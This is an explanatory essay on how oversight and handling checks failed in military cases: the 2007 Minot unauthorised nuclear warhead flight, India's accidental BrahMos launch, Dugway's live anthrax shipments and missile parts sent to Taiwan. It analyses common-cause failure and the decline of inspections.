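# Failures of command, oversight and accountability in high-consequence military systems, and their lessons for military AI

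## How armed forces control weapons that must not be mishandled

High-consequence military systems are weapons, agents and warning networks whose mishandling could kill large numbers of people or start a war. Armed forces control these systems with more rules, witnesses and inspectors than they use for ordinary equipment. These controls sometimes fail, as in August 2007, when a US bomber carried six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without authorisation. Interest in such failures has grown since militaries began using artificial intelligence in targeting, and especially since an AI-assisted strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

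Oversight here means supervision and inspection by people above or outside the unit that does the work. Accountability means the duty to answer for an outcome, with possible sanctions. An officer can be accountable for an outcome without having caused it.

### Why trial and error does not work

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of what armed forces must not mishandle. Military laboratories also keep dangerous pathogens for defensive research, and an escaped microbe can infect people before anyone notices. Strategic warning systems use satellites, radars and command posts to detect incoming missiles, and a false alarm could trigger real retaliation within minutes. Long-range missiles are also dangerous to mishandle because most of them cannot turn back after launch. Air-defence batteries carry a similar risk because their crews may have a minute or less to decide whether a mark on a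 screen is an attacker or an airliner.

Engineers make most technology safer by letting it fail and fixing what failed. Airlines learn from crashes and from thousands of smaller faults that hurt nobody. But the first serious failure with a nuclear weapon may be a catastrophe, and people learn little from success. Suppose a base has moved weapons 3,000 times without an accident. After N independent tries with no failures, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. The base has shown only that the chance of an accident per move is probably under one in a thousand. On nearly all of those moves, a crew that skipped a check would also have avoided an accident.

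Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), engineers rate a possible mishap by its likelihood over a system's lifetime, from one in ten down to one in a trillion, and by its severity, from damage to a weapon up to full nuclear detonation. The usual military risk scale stops at "high", which the Air Force judged insufficient, so it added "very high", "extreme" and "existential". Because nobody can observe a rate of one in a trillion, engineers have to argue for it from the design. Crews have to keep the design's assumptions true, so they must follow nuclear surety procedures exactly as written.

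Surety is the combined safety, security and reliable control of nuclear weapons. The top of the current US rulebook is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction with four standards:

- A weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, must not produce a nuclear yield.
- Nobody may deliberately arm, launch or release a weapon without a proper order.
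- Nobody may do so inadvertently, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
- Nobody may gain access or take unauthorised action, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to a weapon's loss or unauthorised release.

The digital wording is new. In the Department of Defense press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, a senior official said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The older fourth standard, which the Air Force repeated in 2020, required only adequate security. The department defines "prevent", the verb used in these standards, as minimising the possibility of an event, and adds that it "does not imply absolute assurance". The department also leaves each service's existing rules in force until the service rewrites them, so a change in department policy can take time to reach individual units.

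### One weapon, from storage to aircraft

The B-52H bomber carries the AGM-86B, an air-launched cruise missile that can be fitted with a W80-1 nuclear warhead. Under each wing, the bomber takes one pylon, a rack that holds six missiles. A missile with a live warhead looks the same from outside as one with a training or test payload. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), which examined the 2007 flight for the US defense secretary, explains that this resemblance matters at almost every step of handling the missiles.

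The Air Force screens people before they work with nuclear weapons. *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, as extracted on the website The President and the Bomb, requires, among other things, US citizenship, a security clearance with a fresh investigation every five years, and full qualification for the particular job. A certifying official must also vouch for the person's reliability. Supervisors keep evaluating the people they have certified, so certification can lapse at any time. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) also requires every certified service member to take a drug test each calendar year. Much of this was already in place in 2007, when crews worked under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Regulation* (2006). Screening can catch an addict or a security risk, but it is a poor guide to whether the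 people who pass will check a payload.

**Inventory.** The U.S. Air Force's accountability manual (2024) makes one officer answerable for the accuracy of a base's nuclear weapon records. Twice a year, that officer and an independent verifying officer count the weapons "blind". They write the serial numbers they see on a sheet that has only column headings, and then compare the sheet with the database. This guards against the tendency to find the numbers one expects. However, if a missile is already on a pylon and the number can't be seen without taking the weapon apart, the counters may use certified configuration records instead. This leaves a gap, because they are then checking one record against another rather than against the weapon.

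**Authorisation.** Only the President may order the use of a nuclear weapon. Lower authorities may approve moving one around a base or loading it for an exercise. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024), the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers, or a designated deputy may approve weapons for exercises. A crew may fly with them outside a strike mission only when an appropriate authority directs it and the coded lock on the weapon is closed. The Defense Science Board found that in 2007 there was significant confusion over who could approve a move out of the storage area. It urged the Air Force to return that decision to the commander of the wing, the unit that operates the base's bombers.

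**Verification.** This is a physical or documentary check that an item is what the records say it is. On the procedure that the Board reconstructed for 2007, it happens again and again along the route:

1. The breakout crew, who open the storage building, check the payload and safety status of every missile inside before any other work begins.
2. The convoy crew check the payloads again and hitch the trailer to a tow vehicle.
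3. At the aircraft the crew chief, who looks after that particular bomber on the ground, checks them before accepting the load.
4. A load crew attach the pylon and check the status of each missile.
5. The aircrew check every missile on both pylons before they accept the aircraft.

The 2024 rules rely partly on visible signs. A safe AGM-86B has a safing pin in place and an indicator showing a white S on a green background. Units must also have a positive means of telling missiles with warheads from those without, and after loading they confirm electrically that the weapons are safe.

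In 2007 the Air Force let units keep live weapons and dummies in the same building if they marked the dummies visibly. The Board found no written directive specifying the marking. A January 2008 rule change ended this shared storage and required placards on non-nuclear weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Four checks of the payload give ample protection only if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each group misses a live warhead once in a hundred times. If the groups check independently, all four will miss it once in a hundred million times. But if all four trust the same work order, or each assumes that the previous group looked, the base has something closer to one check. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate checks fail for one shared reason.

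Custody is recorded responsibility for a specific weapon, passed from one named person to the next. Crews at bomber bases once compared serial numbers and signed a formal document at every hand-over, from breakout crew to convoy crew to crew chief to aircrew. By 2007 the Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for intercontinental missile warheads. It explained that missile warheads routinely leave the base for their silos, while bomber weapons moved only within the base for exercises.

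A signature leaves a trail for a weapon in transit, and it also obliges somebody to read the weapon's number and put a name to it, which is just as useful for a trip across the airfield. The Board wanted signatures restored for every move of a nuclear-capable cruise missile outside the storage area. There is a reasonable argument for treating transit differently, and an older Department of Defense safety manual drew a similar line by requiring courier receipts for logistic movements. The U.S. Air Force still requires these receipts for bomber weapons. In a 2008 amendment to its munitions maintenance instruction, it clarified how custody passes from one person to another.

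The **two-person rule** requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation involving a nuclear weapon, with narrow exceptions in the safety rules. Each must know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. The U.S. Air Force marks "no-lone zones" where the rule applies, and counts it as a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, whether or not they did. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and nobody with access to the secret information on how to bypass a weapon's safeguards can join one. Wire seals on switches and covers provide evidence if somebody has touched them.

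These controls work well against a lone saboteur and reasonably well against one person's mistake, but they are much weaker when two people share a mistaken belief about what is in front of them.

**Outside inspection.** Each service inspects all its nuclear-certified units. Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body outside the services, monitor these inspections for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer. If a unit fails, the service must tell the responsible assistant secretary of defense within 24 hours. Inspectors also visited in 2007, but the Board complained that units then had to perform only limited tasks in a nuclear readiness inspection, sometimes preparing just one aircraft.

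### From the crew to the defense secretary

An aircrew or loading crew answers to its wing through a squadron and a group. A major command oversees many wings. Air Combat Command had the bombers in 2007, and Global Strike Command has them now. The major command answers to the secretary of defense through the Air Force's leaders. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2015) describes the work of this chain as organising, training, equipping and sustaining the forces.

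A different chain of command governs the use of those forces. US Strategic Command is a combatant command, a headquarters that directs operations with forces from several services. Its commander reports to the secretary of defense, who reports to the President. Officials in both chains have surety duties. The service secretaries certify people, procedures and equipment, while combatant commanders must ensure the safety, security and control of the weapons they are responsible for. A civilian under secretary approves each service's safety rules.

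When there are two lines of command, people can easily assume that someone on the other one is watching. This happened with Strategic Command in 2007. Officers often confuse authority, responsibility and accountability. Authority is the right to give an order and have others obey it, while responsibility is the duty to see that a job gets done. Strategic Command was responsible for nuclear deterrence, which relied partly on B-52s, but it had no B-52s assigned to it or under its operational control. Its commander therefore had no daily authority to correct how crews handled missiles at a bomber base, and he was not accountable for how they did it. The Defense Science Board noted that some people nonetheless assumed his command took a daily interest in bomber operations.

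The Board's remedy was to place parts of the bomber force in turn under Strategic Command's air component, so that whoever held the mission would also have daily authority and accountability. Senator John Warner said in a statement for the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a hearing on the flight, that military leaders answer to civilian authority and subordinates answer to military leaders. That arrangement depends on someone at each level being accountable for the weapons below.

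### Bent Spear and Broken Arrow

US forces report nuclear mishaps under code words. "Broken Arrow" means an accident with a nuclear weapon that has grave results but does not create a risk of war: the weapon burns, its conventional explosive goes off, radioactive material escapes, or the weapon is lost or stolen. One occurred in 1966, when a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. Four hydrogen bombs fell, and the conventional explosive in two went off and scattered plutonium. "Bent Spear" covers a significant event that falls short of an accident, such as serious damage to a weapon or a serious breach in its handling.

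The 2007 flight was a Bent Spear because the Air Force recovered all six warheads intact. This scheme ranks severity by outcome, which can depend a good deal on luck. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the 2008 hearing, said that no breach of nuclear procedures of such magnitude had ever occurred before, which readers would hardly guess from the lower of the two labels. The word "incident" can also mislead. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction reserves "nuclear weapon incident" for intentional acts involving suspected adversaries, criminals or terrorists, which would exclude a crew that flies off with live warheads by mistake.

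## How handling procedures decay: the Minot nuclear flight of 2007

In 2007 the U.S. Air Force was retiring the AGM-129, a stealthy cruise missile that took the same W80-1 warhead as the AGM-86B. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota replaced the warheads with harmless payloads and sent the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. B-52s carried some of them under their wings, twelve at a time, on what the Air Force called tactical ferry flights. According to Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007), flying the missiles would take 8 months instead of the 24 needed for ground shipment, and would save $1.6 million.

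The day after the unauthorised flight, Air Combat Command appointed Major General Douglas Raaberg to investigate it. He interviewed more than seventy witnesses. The Air Force at first withheld his report, and the researcher who requested it waited two years for a redacted copy, as she recounted in Arms Control Wonk's *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA*.

### The change of plan

Minot's munitions squadron originally planned to send two pylons on 30 August, including one numbered G2203. In mid-August the sergeant in charge of weapons maintenance apparently swapped G2203 for another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. Workers removed the warheads from the replacement, and G2203 stayed in its shelter with six live warheads. The swap was sensible and would have done no harm if everyone had heard about it.

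The Defense Science Board found that the movement plan included the swap but the documents crews used for their daily work did not. According to Raaberg, the squadron had a printed weekly schedule, which its representatives signed, and a detailed list of jobs, but the shop chiefs actually used PowerPoint slides that a very junior airman prepared for meetings. After the representatives signed the schedule on 16 August, schedulers entered the swap in the job list but did not update the slides.

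On 22 August the squadron drew up its plan for the following week, and G2203 was on the slides again. The next day's meeting was rushed because the building was about to lose power for scheduled work. A supervisor from the handling section copied the number into his notes, and later from his notes onto a whiteboard. The same mistake went into the wing's formal schedule. By 29 August G2203 was on several lists, all based on the same set of slides.

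Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) says the opposite, that the swap was on the slides but missing from the official schedule. If that were right, the crews would have been safer trusting their informal slides. Raaberg's summaries are inconsistent on this, but his day-by-day account fits the Board's version.

### From the shelter to the aircraft

At 8:20 a.m. on 29 August, the handling team opened the first of two shelters and brought out the pylon that really was ready. Its tow driver was right about the payload but had not checked it. He told Raaberg that he was "under the impression that this package for sure was Tac Ferry".

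The team opened the second shelter at 8:49. G2203 stood inside with four other pylons. The team should first have checked every missile by shining a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and reading the label on the payload. The Board estimated that checking a shelter takes about 45 minutes. According to the security log, this one had been open for 22 minutes when G2203 left.

One airman saw nobody at G2203 with a flashlight or a checklist. He asked a colleague whether the pylon was "good to go", and the colleague said it was. Another team member claimed he had assigned the check to two others. One of those two, who was new to the job, denied being given the task, and Raaberg found him credible.

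While the team was at the shelters, an assistant supervisor in the handling section spoke by phone with the maintenance bay chief. She told him that G2203 had never been through her bay and was not ready. He promised to get back to her. When he could not find G2203 on a schedule on the shared drive, he called the crew at the shelter. A crew member told him that he had the wrong schedule and that the shop chief had written G2203 on the whiteboard. The assistant supervisor found another schedule that listed G2203, read the whiteboard, and let the move go ahead. He never called the bay chief back, and Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if he had.

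This man did consult three records and a colleague, but the whiteboard and the schedule that reassured him contained the same error as the slides. The bay chief had better evidence because she knew which pylons her own people had worked on.

A control centre had to approve the tow. The controller on duty gave permission without checking a database, available to him, that listed G2203 as nuclear-armed. He testified that nobody had trained him to make this check, and his supervisor admitted never having trained any controller to make it. Presenting the findings in the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Major General Richard Newton said that the airmen had been trained and knew their checklists. This seems to be wrong, at least about the controller.

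At the bomber, the crew chief should have checked the payloads before accepting the missiles, but did not. The load crew attached both pylons and confirmed that every missile was in its safe setting, as their manual required. The manual did not require them to check the payloads, and a live warhead can also be in a safe setting, so six live warheads passed the load crew's check.

The bomber stood on the flight line overnight. The next morning its radar navigator, the officer responsible for checking the weapons, looked at one missile under the right wing and none under the left, where G2203 was mounted.

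A spot check of one missile on each pylon would have exposed the mistake, because all six missiles on a pylon had the same kind of payload. Checking a single missile gave only an even chance of finding the mistake, if the navigator had no particular reason to choose one pylon over the other.

### Nine hours at Barksdale

The B-52 took off at 8:40 and landed at 11:23. Its crew did not know that the missiles carried nuclear warheads. They could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they could have jettisoned them over the United States, either one at a time or by dropping a whole pylon.

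The aircraft stood at Barksdale for about nine hours without a special guard. Around 8:30 in the evening, five munitions airmen came to unload it, expecting a routine job. One of them noticed something wrong on the left side and called a supervisor. They shone a flashlight through the missile's window, saw a live warhead, and soon confirmed the other five. They kept the area as secure as they could until security forces arrived, and the Air Force had both pylons in storage by 11 p.m.

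*The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reports that nobody missed the warheads for 36 hours. Newton insisted that the weapons had been secure the whole time because they never left the hands of airmen. When a reporter pressed him about the night at Minot, he conceded that security had fallen short of what the Air Force would have liked. Ordinary flight-line security protects an aircraft against intruders, but it doesn't replace guards who know they are guarding nuclear weapons.

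Like everyone at Minot, the Barksdale airmen believed the missiles carried no nuclear warheads, but they found the warheads because they carried out the check. This suggests that an ordinary crew could have found the mistake.

### How the checks had weakened

The Board found that crews at the B-52 bases had simplified their procedures over the years to work faster, without adequate review above wing level, which helps explain why so many people at Minot did not look.

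Partly because of time pressure, breakout and convoy crews had begun to work at the same time, hitching up the trailer while the storage check was still under way. Some of Raaberg's witnesses also described tow drivers who skipped their own payload check on these jobs if they had confirmed that somebody else had done one. A driver who did this could not catch the mistake if the breakout crew had not looked and a colleague said "good to go" anyway.

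The markings had also become less conspicuous. Crews had once put placards on several sides of an inert pylon and stood orange cones around it. By 2007 Minot's crews were using sheets of printer paper. The Board described a single sheet placed somewhere on the pylon, while Raaberg described one taped to each side. Since the sheets went on the inert pylons, the only outward warning about G2203 was that it had no paper on it, which was easier to overlook than a missing ring of cones would have been. Raaberg called it "simply baffling" that nobody noticed, but he also found that crews were never consistent about how many sheets they used or where they put them, which seems to make the mistake easier to understand.

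A signed hand-over could have forced someone to look, but the Air Force had dropped it for bomber weapons. A blank hand-over form, dated 1978, was still available on an Air Force website, but Raaberg knew of nobody who used it. G2203 should also have come with a build-up sheet listing the missiles and warheads by serial number, but the maintenance section had left it out of the package.

Some crews had also come to read the checklists less strictly. The checklists told the breakout crew and the aircrew to "verify which payload is installed", but the Board found in interviews with other crews that some did not take "verify" to mean a physical check. A member of such a crew could consult a schedule, or simply ask, and honestly believe he had followed the checklist. The same checklist applied to every nuclear-capable cruise missile, whatever its payload, and nothing in the rules made the check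 optional for missiles thought to be inert.

The navigator's habit had a similar history. The navigator told investigators that training had covered only a spot check, and some squadron members agreed that spot checks had become normal there. According to Raaberg, the initial B-52 course did not teach crews to inspect every weapon, but their later instructors assumed that it had. Nobody in this crew had touched a real cruise missile of either type. Minot had written a ferry-flight course that explained how to check each missile, and had shared it with Barksdale. But Barksdale gave its crews a binder to read by themselves, and its programme neglected the navigator's duties.

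Newton called the flight an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen, and said the procedures were sound. He was right that some people, including the Barksdale ground crew, still followed them. Raaberg thought that Minot's aircrews would have found the warheads, and that Barksdale's schedulers would have caught the original error. On this view, it was partly bad luck that the flight combined Minot's schedulers with a Barksdale aircrew, the weaker group at each base.

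But the rest of the evidence makes it hard to call the incident "isolated". The simultaneous towing, the paper signs and the spot checks had all become habits before that week. The Board found confusion about the rules among crews not involved in the flight. Two months earlier, a two-person handling crew at Minot had failed a surprise test of this same storage check, and the sergeant on that crew was on the team that took G2203 out. Newton himself spoke of an "erosion of adherence" to handling standards at both bases, which suggests a gradual decline.

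### Why four checks can fail together

Minot shows how large an effect a common-cause failure can have. Nobody has measured how often crews there missed a payload, so the figures that follow are only an illustration.

Four independent checks that each miss 1 time in 100 all fail together, as before, once in 100 million times. Now suppose that once in 1,000 moves, everybody shares a belief that the missiles are inert, and every crew skips its check. The chance of a joint failure becomes:

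0.001 + (0.999 × 0.00000001) ≈ 0.00100001

The risk is now about 1 in 1,000, roughly 100,000 times higher than before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared belief. A fifth check of the same kind would make almost no difference, because the fifth crew would believe the same thing and skip it too. If crews held the shared belief half as often, the risk would halve.

An inspector who watched one crew at a time would struggle to see the problem. Each crew's miss rate has risen only from 1% to about 1.1%, and telling those rates apart reliably would take tens of thousands of observed checks. The danger is that the crews fail on the same occasion, so an inspector has to follow one weapon through all of its checks.

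A shared belief may not make every crew skip its check. The airmen at Barksdale believed that the missiles were inert and looked anyway. But even if the belief gives each crew only an even chance of missing the warhead, all four will miss it one time in sixteen when they share that belief. Joint failure is then still about 6,000 times more likely than with independent checks.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 may also be too generous. On ferry flights it was normal to believe that the missiles had no warheads, because the programme existed to move missiles without them. One witness from Barksdale's operations group told Raaberg that "we're only ferrying 'carcasses' from point A to point B". Crews who thought this way were right on earlier flights, so skipping a check had no visible consequences. If everyone skips the checks because the load is supposed to be harmless, safety depends entirely on whether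 the schedule is correct.

The useful remedy is a check that does not depend on what is written on the whiteboard or what the last crew said. Raaberg recommended testing every missile leaving the storage area with a Geiger counter or similar radiation detector. People can skip this test too, so it helps only if the convoy cannot leave without a reading.

### India's accidental missile launch

The same mechanism may appear in other forces. On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the missile flew 124 km inside the country in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, and that air defences did not shoot it down. It damaged a wall in a residential area and hurt nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). A lawyer for the Indian government later told the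 Delhi High Court that the misfire could have led to war, as reported in The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

India's Defence Ministry first blamed the accidental missile launch on a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (India News Diary, *Defence Ministry issues statement on Accidental Firing of Missile*, 2022). Pakistan's Press Information Department called this explanation simplistic and asked what safeguards India had against accidental launches (*Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile*, 2022). In August 2022 the Indian Air Force announced that a court of inquiry had instead traced the launch to three officers' departures from standard procedure.

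When one of these officers challenged his dismissal, the air force told the court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. The convoy's commander should have made sure that the connectors of every missile on the launcher were disconnected before the convoy moved as part of an inspection. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, quotes a further finding that the combat crew knew the connectors were attached and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching Combat Missile".

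As at Minot, someone left out an early step, and the people who could have caught the omission let the work continue. The setting was similar too. The Board found that Minot's crews had come to treat handling nuclear weapons as an exercise rather than a serious operation, and according to NDTV, the BrahMos launch happened during a simulation exercise. An inspection team was auditing that exercise at the time, according to BW Businessworld's *Commanding Officer, Others To Blame For Accidentally Firing BrahMos Missile Into Pakistan*.

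The Indian case does not fit the calculation above very well, however. At Minot, every crew was wrong about what it was handling. According to the Indian findings, the combat crew knew the true state of the missile and still did not intervene. They may have assumed that the drill would stop short of a launch, or that the launcher's commander had the situation under control, but this is a guess. The connectors presumably explain how a launch command could reach a live missile, but they do not explain why anyone gave the command.

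The findings also need some caution. The court of inquiry heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*, but the air force presented the inquiry's conclusions to the High Court while defending a dismissal. The officer who sued maintains that he acted in "complete obedience" of the standard procedure. If he is right, the written procedure itself may have been inadequate, unlike at Minot, where the written checks would have found the warheads if people had carried them out.

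## How senior oversight misses the decay

Crews at Minot developed their shortcuts over years. During that time the bomber wing was under a numbered air force, a major command, the Air Force staff and the defense secretary's office, and inspectors visited regularly. The Defense Science Board found that inspectors at several levels had failed to notice crews changing their procedures. It blamed this partly on senior leaders paying less and less attention to nuclear weapons after the Cold War.

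### Whose daily job it was

During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and refuelling tankers under one four-star general. The Air Force dissolved it in June 1992. The bombers went to Air Combat Command, the tankers to Air Mobility Command, and the missiles first to Air Combat Command and then to Air Force Space Command. None of these commands had nuclear weapons as its main mission.

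Air Force leaders had some reason to expect trouble. They had earlier moved transport aircraft and special operations units out of a command dominated by fighters, because it struggled to give them enough attention. They put the bombers under 8th Air Force, a headquarters with a bomber tradition dating to the Second World War, to protect them from the same neglect. But they then gave 8th Air Force several non-nuclear missions, cut its staff, and moved supervision of operations, training and maintenance up to Air Combat Command. As a result, 8th Air Force had no day-to-day responsibility for its own B-52s. In the Air Force component that served Strategic Command, 13 of 31 positions were empty.

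The Board compared the most senior people who dealt mainly with nuclear weapons in 1990 with their counterparts in 2007:

| Organisation | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary's office (safety and security) | An assistant who reported directly to the secretary | A deputy to an assistant with several other missions |
| Joint Staff | Two-star officer | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force staff | Two-star general | Colonel |
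| Combatant command | Four-star general | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force major command | Four-star general (the same person) | Colonel |
| Bomber headquarters | Two three-star generals | One three-star general with several other missions |

At Strategic Command, 24 offices shared the nuclear mission. The most senior officer there who worked on it every day was one grade below the one listed in the table, and was filling a post meant for someone more senior.

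The Board accepted that there were good reasons for most of these changes. The Soviet Union had collapsed, the arsenal was shrinking, and Strategic Command had taken on space, missile defence and network warfare. The harm came from almost every headquarters cutting back at once. Each could assume that another still had a nuclear staff and cut its own, much as each crew at Minot relied on the crew before it.

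The work also shrank more slowly than the arsenal. The United States planned to cut its deployed strategic warheads by about three quarters between the late 1980s and 2012. But the number of types of nuclear aircraft, missiles and warheads in the Air Force fell only from 20 to 13 between 1990 and 2007, and each remaining type needed its own training, procedures and spare parts.

Rank is an imperfect measure of attention, and a four-star general would probably not have seen the paper signs in Minot's storage shelters either. The 8th Air Force evidence seems stronger to me than the table, because it shows that a specific headquarters stopped doing a specific job.

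The neglect also affected the crews, who told the Board that they spent between 5% and 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. The course for new B-52 crews included one nuclear session in a simulator and no nuclear training flights, and its instructors were not qualified for nuclear work. An experienced aircraft commander said, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." With wars under way in Iraq and Afghanistan, the conventional mission would naturally have looked more important.

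### What the inspectors tested

Inspection should catch what busy commanders miss. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, to review how the department managed nuclear weapons. Schlesinger's panel, the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, described the inspection system in *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008).

The Air Force used two main kinds of inspection. A surety inspection tested whether a unit followed the safety and security rules, and had to take place at least every 18 months. A readiness inspection tested whether the unit could carry out its wartime mission, but these could be five years apart, so someone could serve a whole tour at a nuclear base without going through one. If a readiness inspection called for only one bomber, the commander could presumably pick the best crews.

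Units also knew when inspectors were coming. Even a "no-notice" inspection began 72 hours after the unit heard about it, whereas Strategic Air Command had given less than an hour's warning. Its inspectors had typically tested safety, readiness and general effectiveness in one visit. Their successors tested these separately, which made it harder to follow a weapon through every check, as someone would have needed to do at Minot. Inspectors' average experience in nuclear jobs also fell, from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 years in 2007.

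The results were still reassuring. According to figures from Air Combat Command's inspector general, units passed all nine surety inspections in fiscal year 2006 and all nine in fiscal year 2007, which ended a month after the Minot flight. Inspectors did sometimes fail units, and only five of ten inspections had ended in a pass in 2003. With so few inspections, a perfect score could also be partly luck. But senior officers could not tell from the scores what was happening in the storage area.

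Schlesinger's panel found another weakness when it widened its review to the whole department (Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, *Review of the DoD Nuclear Mission*, 2008). Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency evaluated the same tasks as the services' own inspectors, using the same criteria. A second team with the same list will catch some of the first team's slips, but it will also miss whatever the list omits. The panel wanted the agency to evaluate the services' inspectors instead of inspecting the units again.

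### Anthrax that had passed its test

A long run of passes may mean that nothing is wrong, or that the test can't detect what is wrong. The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah relied on such a test for more than a decade. Its laboratory grew anthrax spores, killed them with gamma radiation, and supplied them to other laboratories for work such as testing detectors. After irradiating a batch, the staff tried to grow bacteria from a sample. If nothing grew, they certified the batch as dead.

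In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these certified batches. In July, a Defense Department review committee reported that more than half of the supposedly dead batches in Dugway's stock contained live spores. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015, though nobody is known to have fallen ill.

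The arithmetic of sampling shows how a test like this can mislead. Suppose that ten live spores survive in a batch and that the staff test one twentieth of it. If the spores are scattered at random, the chance that the sample contains none of them is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The batch would then pass about six times in ten. Testing a tenth of the batch would still miss the survivors about one time in three. The certificate for the whole batch can be wrong even when the sample contains no live spores and the technician does everything correctly. Radiation may also damage some spores without killing them, so that they grow too slowly for the test to detect.

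The review committee found no single root cause. The department's laboratories used different methods to kill spores and to test whether they were dead, and little scientific evidence supported those methods. An Army investigation released in January 2016 also found no single cause, but it criticised leaders at Dugway for complacency.

Because federal controls on dangerous pathogens did not apply to dead material, the certificate also meant that the people who received a batch had little reason to handle it as dangerous or to test it again. Regulators knew little about how often laboratories elsewhere failed to kill a pathogen completely. In 2016 GAO identified 21 such cases since 2003, of which the regulators had initially identified ten.

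Unlike at Minot, people at Dugway carried out the check and it still failed, so stricter obedience would not have solved the problem. In both cases, though, people at the receiving end discovered the failure by looking for themselves.

### Warnings without a response

Senior leaders had several warnings about the state of the nuclear forces. The Board's 2008 report includes extracts from three of them.

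The bombers came off daily alert in 1991. In 1995 a committee on nuclear weapons surety found that bomber units were still proud and highly competent, but warned that this depended on people trained in the old system and that attitudes would change as they left. By 2007 most of the people who handled the bombers' weapons had never served on nuclear alert.

In 1998 a Defense Science Board panel described a "precipitous decline" in attention to nuclear issues at Air Force headquarters, and noted that the command responsible for the bombers had stopped nuclear readiness inspections for three years. The Air Force's chief of staff responded by creating a directorate for nuclear issues, but he also gave it the job of countering the spread of weapons to other countries, which diluted its attention again.

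By 2006 another of the Board's panels had called senior attention across the department "minimal at best" and proposed a new assistant secretary of defense for strategic weapons. The Board asked for a similar post after Minot, and so did Schlesinger's panel in December 2008.

According to the Board, senior leaders seemed to receive these reports well but carried out very few of the recommendations with lasting effect. I think their inaction was partly understandable. The warnings were mostly about expertise, careers and organisation, and none of the extracts mentions a crew that skipped a check. The 1995 and 1998 reports even praised the operating units. A busy official could reasonably conclude that the problem lay in the future and would not get much worse in the next year, but the same reasoning could justify another delay the year after.

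Other warnings were much more specific. From 2002, auditors and inspectors reported that depot staff were failing to open and inspect shipping containers as the rules required. This was the mistake that sent parts of four nuclear missiles to Taiwan.

### Four missile parts in Taiwan

The Minuteman III is the US land-based intercontinental missile. Its Mk-12 forward section contains the devices that arm and fuse the warhead. The section has no explosives or nuclear material, but its design is secret.

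On 8 March 2005 the Defense Logistics Agency, which stores and ships supplies for all the services, sent ten of these assemblies from its depot at Hill Air Force Base in Utah to a missile base in Wyoming. Twenty days later the base returned four of them. According to an official timeline reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the four went to the depot's unclassified warehouse by mistake, in inaccurately labelled containers. The person who received them on 30 March marked them as helicopter batteries without opening the containers.

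The missile parts stayed on the shelf for more than a year. In June 2006 the depot received an order from Taiwan for four helicopter batteries, and on 1 August it began shipping the missile parts instead. Three arrived in October and the fourth in November.

The Pentagon made the mistake public in March 2008. In the U.S. Air Force's *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*, a Joint Staff general said the United States had regained custody within a few hours of hearing from Taiwanese officials. His account left out much of what had happened. Gates appointed Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, to investigate. Donald (2008) found in *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* that the Defense Logistics Agency had received a discrepancy report about the shipment in January 2007. The Army office that handled the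 sale did not follow it up until June. The logistics agency authorised disposal of the items without finding out what they were, and did not resolve the report until March 2008. By then Taiwan's military had held the parts for about 17 months.

Investigators also found a fifth assembly at the same depot, stored as a different kind of battery. It had arrived by a similar route about a year after the first four. The Air Force could not say exactly how many of these assemblies it should have, because its records of manufacture and disposal were incomplete. An audit some months after the shipment had sampled 21 types of missile component and found that 20 were not properly accounted for, according to a newspaper report cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

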